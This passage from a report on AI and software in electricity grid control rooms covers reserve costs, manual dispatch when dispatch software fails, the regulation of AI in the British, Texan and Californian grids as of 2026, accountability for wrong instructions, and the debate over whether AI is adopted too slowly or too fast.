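Holding the extra 500 MW of reserve only when the solar forecast looks doubtful would be much cheaper. NESO recorded errors of 1 GW on about 18 days a year, but nobody knows in advance which days those will be. If NESO held the reserve for 12 daylight hours on 55 doubtful days, this would cost about £12 million, or 40% of the saving. The true cost could be higher, because reserve tends to be more expensive on difficult days.

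### When the dispatch software stops

North American grid operators must be able to keep control without their main control centre. The reliability standard EOP-008 allows them up to two hours to switch to the backup and requires a yearly test of at least two hours. ERCOT has control centres in Taylor and Bastrop, and CAISO has them in Folsom and Lincoln. NESO's main control room is in Wokingham, with a standby elsewhere.

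A second building protects against a fire or a flood, but less against a software fault, because a backup that runs the same program can fail in the same way, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. Another standard, TOP-010, now requires a monitor that warns operators when their alarm system has stopped working. A similar monitor for forecasts would make sense. It would check that the numbers were still changing and roughly matched actual output.

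A more likely problem is that the control centre works normally but the dispatch calculation fails. Operators can then give instructions manually, which ERCOT in Texas calls verbal dispatch instructions and CAISO in California calls exceptional dispatches. Meanwhile, automatic frequency control keeps correcting small imbalances. The failure also leaves the market without new prices, so under its rules ERCOT reuses those from the last successful run.

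People who take over from the software can't work at its speed. ERCOT's 30 million instructions a year come to about 285 every five minutes. Ten people, each giving one instruction by telephone every two minutes, would give 25 in the same time. They would have to concentrate on the biggest plants and leave the rest at their last targets.

An instruction to carry on as before is reasonable for a gas plant but not for a battery. A battery with 60 MWh left that keeps discharging at 100 MW is empty after 36 minutes. As batteries replace gas plants, operators will need a different default for the batteries, such as gradually reducing output as the charge runs low.

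Britain has a better starting point, because plant owners already have their own production plans and the Grid Code requires them to follow those plans if the control room's computers fail. Engineers can then telephone the plants whose output has to change. The plans don't properly account for full transmission lines, but they give every plant a sensible default when central instructions stop. NESO should preserve this fallback as it moves towards more central optimisation.

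The yearly test of the backup centre doesn't show how often crews practise dispatching without the software, because they spend its two hours using the same programs in another building. After the bulk dispatch fault, NESO's engineers instructed batteries by hand for more than three weeks, but they had been working that way until a few days before the fault. If it had happened after ten years of automation, many of them might never have instructed batteries by hand.

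Regular practice of manual dispatch on the real grid would be fairly cheap. Balancing cost £47.3 million in the week of that fault, or about £280,000 an hour. If manual dispatch raised that by 10%, an hour of practice every month would cost about £340,000 a year. Operators could also use a quiet hour on the real grid to check that the telephone numbers still worked, though a simulator would be safer for rehearsing emergencies.

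### The rules in late 2026

No binding rule in the three grids deals specifically with AI in control rooms. General reliability and security rules cover some of the risks, and regulators have added voluntary guidance.

| Rule or guidance | Where it applies | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC reliability standards | Texas and California | Yes | Backup control, training, alarms and regular checks on the state of the grid |
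| NERC cybersecurity standards | Texas and California | Yes | Access to control systems, software changes, suppliers and recovery |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Texas | Yes | Certain intentionally harmful or discriminatory uses of AI |
| Licence conditions, Grid Code and cybersecurity regulations | Great Britain | Yes | Operation and security of the system, whatever software it uses |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Great Britain | No | Governance, risk, staff skills and human oversight |

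The North American standards apply to an operator whether its software uses fixed rules or a neural network. Schlottmann notes in *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* that AI doesn't change companies' basic obligations, and Dziho recommends fitting AI into the existing framework. This approach works well for questions such as who may log in to a control system, but less well for forecasts.

The cybersecurity standards protect equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts the next day's wind may not be covered, although a bad forecast could leave the grid short of power plants the next evening.

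A learned model can also change without anyone installing new software. ERCOT retrains its seven battery models every morning. Under CIP-010, the standard on software changes, operators track installed programs, network ports and security patches, but it is unclear whether a retrained model counts as a change. A full test every morning would make daily retraining impractical, but without any test, the model's behaviour could change substantially without anyone noticing. A sensible compromise would be to test each new model automatically on a fixed set of difficult past days, and to use the previous day's model if the new one did badly.

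Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has little bearing on grid balancing. It bans developing or using AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully, so an honest forecasting error would not break it. The state's attorney general enforces the law. ERCOT includes its requirements in its AI strategy, along with the cybersecurity standards and the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

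CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, also offers voluntary principles for AI in industrial control systems, which Wills discusses in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*. CISA asks operators to understand the technology and consider how they use it before connecting it to physical equipment.

Ofgem has chosen not to write detailed rules because, it argues, they would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes so quickly. It considers the existing framework adequate, so its AI guidance adds good practice without replacing any legal duty. Ofgem asks companies to justify choosing AI over older technology, examine how it could fail, and consider side effects such as the loss of staff skills. It also warns against trusting AI too little as well as too much.

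Energy UK (2025), the industry's trade association, wanted the first draft softened. It objected to an expectation that companies would appoint an AI officer and asked for "should be" to be changed to "could be". The current version says that companies should consider the benefits of appointing one. The concession is small, since a job title does little for safety, but it shows how guidance can be weakened during consultation.

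In June 2026 Ofgem asked companies how they make sure their AI works properly, including in system balancing, to help it decide whether more guidance was needed, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026). The British government has also commissioned an independent review. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* makes recommendations on governing increasingly autonomous AI, which the present guidance barely covers. The European Union has gone further and classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in electricity supply, but its law does not govern British or American control rooms.

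### Who answers for a wrong instruction

Suppose a badly wrong wind forecast from a supplier leads a reserve tool to recommend too little reserve, an engineer approves the recommendation, and customers lose power. In Britain, NESO would have to answer for the decision, because Ofgem holds organisations accountable for the consequences of the AI they use. Buying a forecast doesn't transfer that responsibility to the supplier, although NESO might have a claim under its contract. In Texas and California, the registered operator likewise remains responsible for meeting the reliability standards.

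A grid operator can be accountable to a regulator without having to compensate anyone for its mistakes. NESO recovers balancing costs through charges on electricity suppliers, so customers normally pay for an expensive mistake. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, the protection governments have against lawsuits. Texans who lost money because of a faulty dispatch program would therefore find it very hard to sue ERCOT for damages, and would have to rely on the state's regulator and legislature for a remedy.

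The engineer's position is less clear, because the North American standards define an operating instruction as a command "by operating personnel", which does not fit a five-minute target that nobody reviewed. Someone who approves hundreds of instructions at once can't fairly be blamed for each one. Responsibility for such a system should rest mostly with the managers who decided how many instructions one person would approve and what checks the software would run first.

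Plant owners are a final check on operating instructions. They must obey an instruction unless it is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal limits. They can therefore refuse one that would damage a turbine, but not one that is safe for the plant and bad for the grid.

### Too slow or too fast

Some analysts think caution is the bigger problem. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which only 23% of grid operators used AI in daily operations such as demand forecasting, while about 70% used it to plan and manage their equipment. CSIS points out that even mature tools are not used on a large scale in the United States, where congestion on power lines costs more than $20 billion a year.

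In *Why can't utilities innovate?*, Roberts (2026) describes an industry in which every company wants to be the third to try a new technology, because the first bears the cost of mistakes that the others can learn from. Strict rules would add to that cost.

Delaying the use of software that sets a power line's limit according to the weather can be expensive. A line with a fixed limit of 1,000 MW might safely carry 1,150 MW on a cool, windy day. If the extra 150 MW is wind power that replaces gas at £80/MWh, it saves £12,000 an hour, or £24 million over 2,000 such hours a year. The software could overestimate the limit and cause the line to overheat, but engineers can cap the increase and return to the fixed limit whenever the weather data stop. If the data stopped for 1% of those hours, returning to the fixed limit would reduce the savings by only £240,000 a year.

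The case that companies are adopting AI faster than regulators can oversee it rests on evidence such as KPMG's assessment and New York's need to ask its utilities what AI they have. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports a similar view among participants in a workshop that Ofgem ran in February 2026, who held that AI brings benefits only once companies can demonstrate that it is safe and secure. They were not speaking for Ofgem. A company can save money with an unsafe tool for a while, but one serious failure could set back better tools too.

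The survey counts how many operators use AI, while KPMG assessed how well one operator manages it. Adoption can be slow across the industry and still too fast at a particular company, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. The argument is about which uses need strict checks. A line limit that returns to a safe value by itself needs fewer checks than a program like the Grand Optimiser, whose errors could affect energy and reserve together. Requiring the same approval process for both would delay the line limit without making the optimiser much safer.

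Rules also can't solve the problem of getting a company to go first. Roberts's guest Quinn Nakayama, of the Californian utility PG&E, proposes paying one to do it. The funder could require that company to publish its near misses as well as its savings, so that the companies that follow can learn from both.
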